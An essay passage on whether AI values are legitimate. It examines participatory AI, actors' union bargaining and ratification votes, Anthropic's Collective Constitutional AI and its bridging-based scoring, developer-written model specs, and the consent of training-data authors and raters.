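In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out and challenge Himmelreich's first objection. Himmelreich thinks participation may be worthwhile where power is coercive, has pervasive effects, or involves people in a shared system of cooperation. He argues that AI on its own does none of this, and that a court that uses AI is coercive because it is a court. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people can no longer opt out of AI, since hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They add that designers build values into a system, for example when they define what counts as "fair".

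The design of chatbots is a better reason for giving the public a say in their values than the difficulty of opting out. Nobody can opt out of electricity or spreadsheets either, and few people want a public say over spreadsheets. But a chatbot, unlike a spreadsheet, has to respond in some way to a question about immigration, and one company's choice of response reaches everyone who asks. People can still close the chatbot, so the case for a public say is strongest where a school or a benefits office has chosen the model for them.

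Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is costly, and want representative groups to take part rather than everybody. Another reply to the concern about cost, published in Tech Policy Press, is that a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for public input at speed and scale. Zimmermann et al., in *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

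Collective bargaining avoids some of Himmelreich's objections. Unions already exist, their members pay for them, and the law recognises them, so they aren't a duplicate layer of government. They can also strike. Maas and Moreno Inglés think real control would include the power to refuse an AI system altogether, which companies rarely offer the people they consult. But the worry about moral short-sightedness applies to unions too, because a union answers to its members and may overlook people like the German dubbing actors who lose work when an American actor agrees to a replica.

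### Whom a union speaks for

Only about 18% of eligible SAG-AFTRA members voted for the 2026 film and television contract. Less than 2% voted against it, and about 81% didn't vote. In 2023, about 30% voted yes, according to SAG-AFTRA's figures.

By Simmons's conditions, the silence of those 81 members is better evidence of consent than the silence of a website owner. The union told them about the vote, gave them a deadline and let them object without penalty. They probably accepted that the people who voted would decide. Accepting that does not mean they agreed with the contract, let alone with the values of a model trained on their films.

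The union has a decent justification for binding dissenters to a contract. They had an equal vote, they receive the same raises, and they can replace their leaders. If each actor could accept worse terms, studios would hire the cheapest and the contract would protect nobody. These reasons are strong for minimum pay and rules that restrict the employer, but weaker for giving away something personal. SAG-AFTRA seems to recognise this, since its contracts generally leave consent to a digital replica with the individual actor.

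The length of a contract also matters to dissenters, because an actor who changes her mind about AI in 2027 will still be bound by a decision made in 2026. Some members thought four years was too long when AI was changing so fast, according to Media City Groove. The studios had proposed the extra year, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that the union agreed after employers made it worthwhile.

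A ratification vote justifies much less to people who couldn't take part. Union contracts and extended collective licences can bind people who never joined, but a legislature gives them that authority. Non-members can reasonably ask for fair treatment, and those covered by a licence can also ask for an easy way to opt out. People outside the bargaining unit, such as independent musicians, haven't authorised anything.

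The vote has no authority over workers in countries with few unions. It could harm them if developers responded to stricter American contracts by buying more work in places where workers cannot refuse it. A union might reduce this risk by insisting that a developer offer the same terms to foreign workers, but it would be acting for those workers without their authorization. Vincent and colleagues suggest that geographic and religious communities should also pool their information and appoint trusted representatives to bargain over it. This would include people who have no union. But unions hold elections, and it is very unclear who would be entitled to sign a contract on behalf of a religion.

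### Asking the public

Gabriel thinks the main problem is finding principles that people widely consider fair, because reasonable people will always disagree about morality. Programming one moral theory into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it. He considers three alternatives: principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights; principles they would choose behind the veil of ignorance; and principles they choose by voting and discussion. Citing Simmons, Gabriel argues that a democratic process can make principles binding in a way that their merits alone don't, because people have actually endorsed them.

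Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a version of this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, using a website called Polis, which sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, which favours statements with support in both groups.

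Suppose one group has 900 people and the other 100:

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement A** | 80% | 75% | 79.5% | 0.60 |
| **Statement B** | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 0.29 |

More people support B, but A scores higher. This protects the minority from being outvoted, but it also removes questions the groups disagree on. In the actual exercise, conflicting statements about whether the common good should come before individual liberty didn't make the final list.

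About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version and was about as capable. The two models expressed similar political views, so public input had improved where the principles came from without noticeably changing how representative the model's opinions were. Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, when it trained Claude 3.

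In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries, and changed some passages. Both companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. This is closer to consultation than to citizen power on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation", and she considered consultation tokenism. A company still learns where the public disagrees with it, and publishing the results makes them harder to ignore.

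A larger sample wouldn't fix this. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a survey that asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many said they wanted more time outside work. Their answers are useful, but they didn't vote on any rules, and the survey left out everyone who doesn't use Claude. Balanced training data can't replace a vote either. The Norwegian agreement is meant to keep newspaper text representative, but the people who wrote that text didn't decide anything about how the model behaves.

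*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that derives principles from people's reasons and values, and then evaluates those principles. Its criteria include clarity and coherence, from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and fairness and consensus, from Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. Passing such a test could show that the principles are good enough for people to accept. In Simmons's terms, this would help to justify them, but it wouldn't show that anyone had agreed to them.

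A public process can also endorse something terrible. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. So a public vote probably needs limits that protect minorities, like those in most democracies, and somebody has to write those limits too.

### Principles written by developers

For now, AI companies write the rules for their own models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and thanks contributors inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises its guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes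 the Spec and sets the boundaries within which other developers and users direct the models.

There is a good case for this arrangement. Somebody has to write detailed rules, and the staff know most about how models fail. Publishing the rules lets outsiders check a model's behaviour against the company's stated intentions and criticise both. Joe Carlsmith, who helped to write Claude's constitution, discussed such documents and took questions at Yale Law School (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). Users who dislike one company's rules can try another's model, and governments can overrule any of these companies. A company also imposes fewer values when its model follows users' wishes more closely.

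These are mostly reasons to think the rules will be good, so they support justification more than legitimacy. Critics can question the people who write the rules but can't vote them out. The argument that users consent because they can leave resembles Locke's argument about the traveller on the road. It is fairly convincing for someone who picks a chatbot at home, but much less so for someone whose employer or hospital picked it. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "help shape", which is hard to achieve while the company alone decides which suggestions to adopt.

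Even if nearly everyone accepts a company's basic values, that isn't enough to show that it imposes very little, as Gabriel's discussion of AI ethics codes suggests. People agree that AI should be fair, but some mean only that it should treat people without bias, while others also care about who gains and who loses from it. "Minimise harm" is just as popular, and just as unclear when a user asks for help with a strike. The company's authority matters most in cases like these, where its stated values don't settle the answer.

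*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that the best principles would come from a fair process of social deliberation and have people's active endorsement. A developer could move toward this by letting a randomly chosen panel decide a defined set of contested questions and committing in advance to follow the panel's decisions. The developer would give up some control, but it would have a much better answer for anyone who asked why the model behaves as it does.

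### Is consent necessary but not sufficient?

Treating workers' consent as necessary but not sufficient for legitimate values would accommodate most of these objections. A developer would need permission from the people whose work it uses, and then endorsement from the people the model affects.

The condition is impossible to meet if taken strictly. Failing to ask one blogger would make a model's values illegitimate, however good the public process, and nobody can ask the dead for permission to use their letters. Simmons accepts a similar result for governments and concludes that nearly all of them are illegitimate. A critic of AI could accept the same result for models, but then a model's values would be illegitimate whether its developer honoured every refusal it could find or downloaded pirate libraries.

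A real opportunity to refuse is a more useful condition. Developers would have to tell people how their work would be used, give them time to decide, and make refusal easy and free of punishment. They would then have to pay anyone they missed or remove that person's work. This condition would separate careful developers from careless ones, but it mainly concerns a developer's right to use the work. A company could satisfy it and still have no good claim to choose a model's values for everyone else.

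Raters are the main exception, because their consent and freedom to disagree affect how a model's principles work in practice. Suppose a citizens' panel wrote a good guideline on political balance, but a contractor dismissed any rater who questioned the contractor's interpretation of it. The model would learn only the contractor's version. A good law fails in a similar way if the government can sack judges for their rulings. A contract that protected raters who recorded their disagreement would probably do more to make the model's values legitimate than a much larger payment to newspapers, even if the newspapers and their reporters deserve the money.
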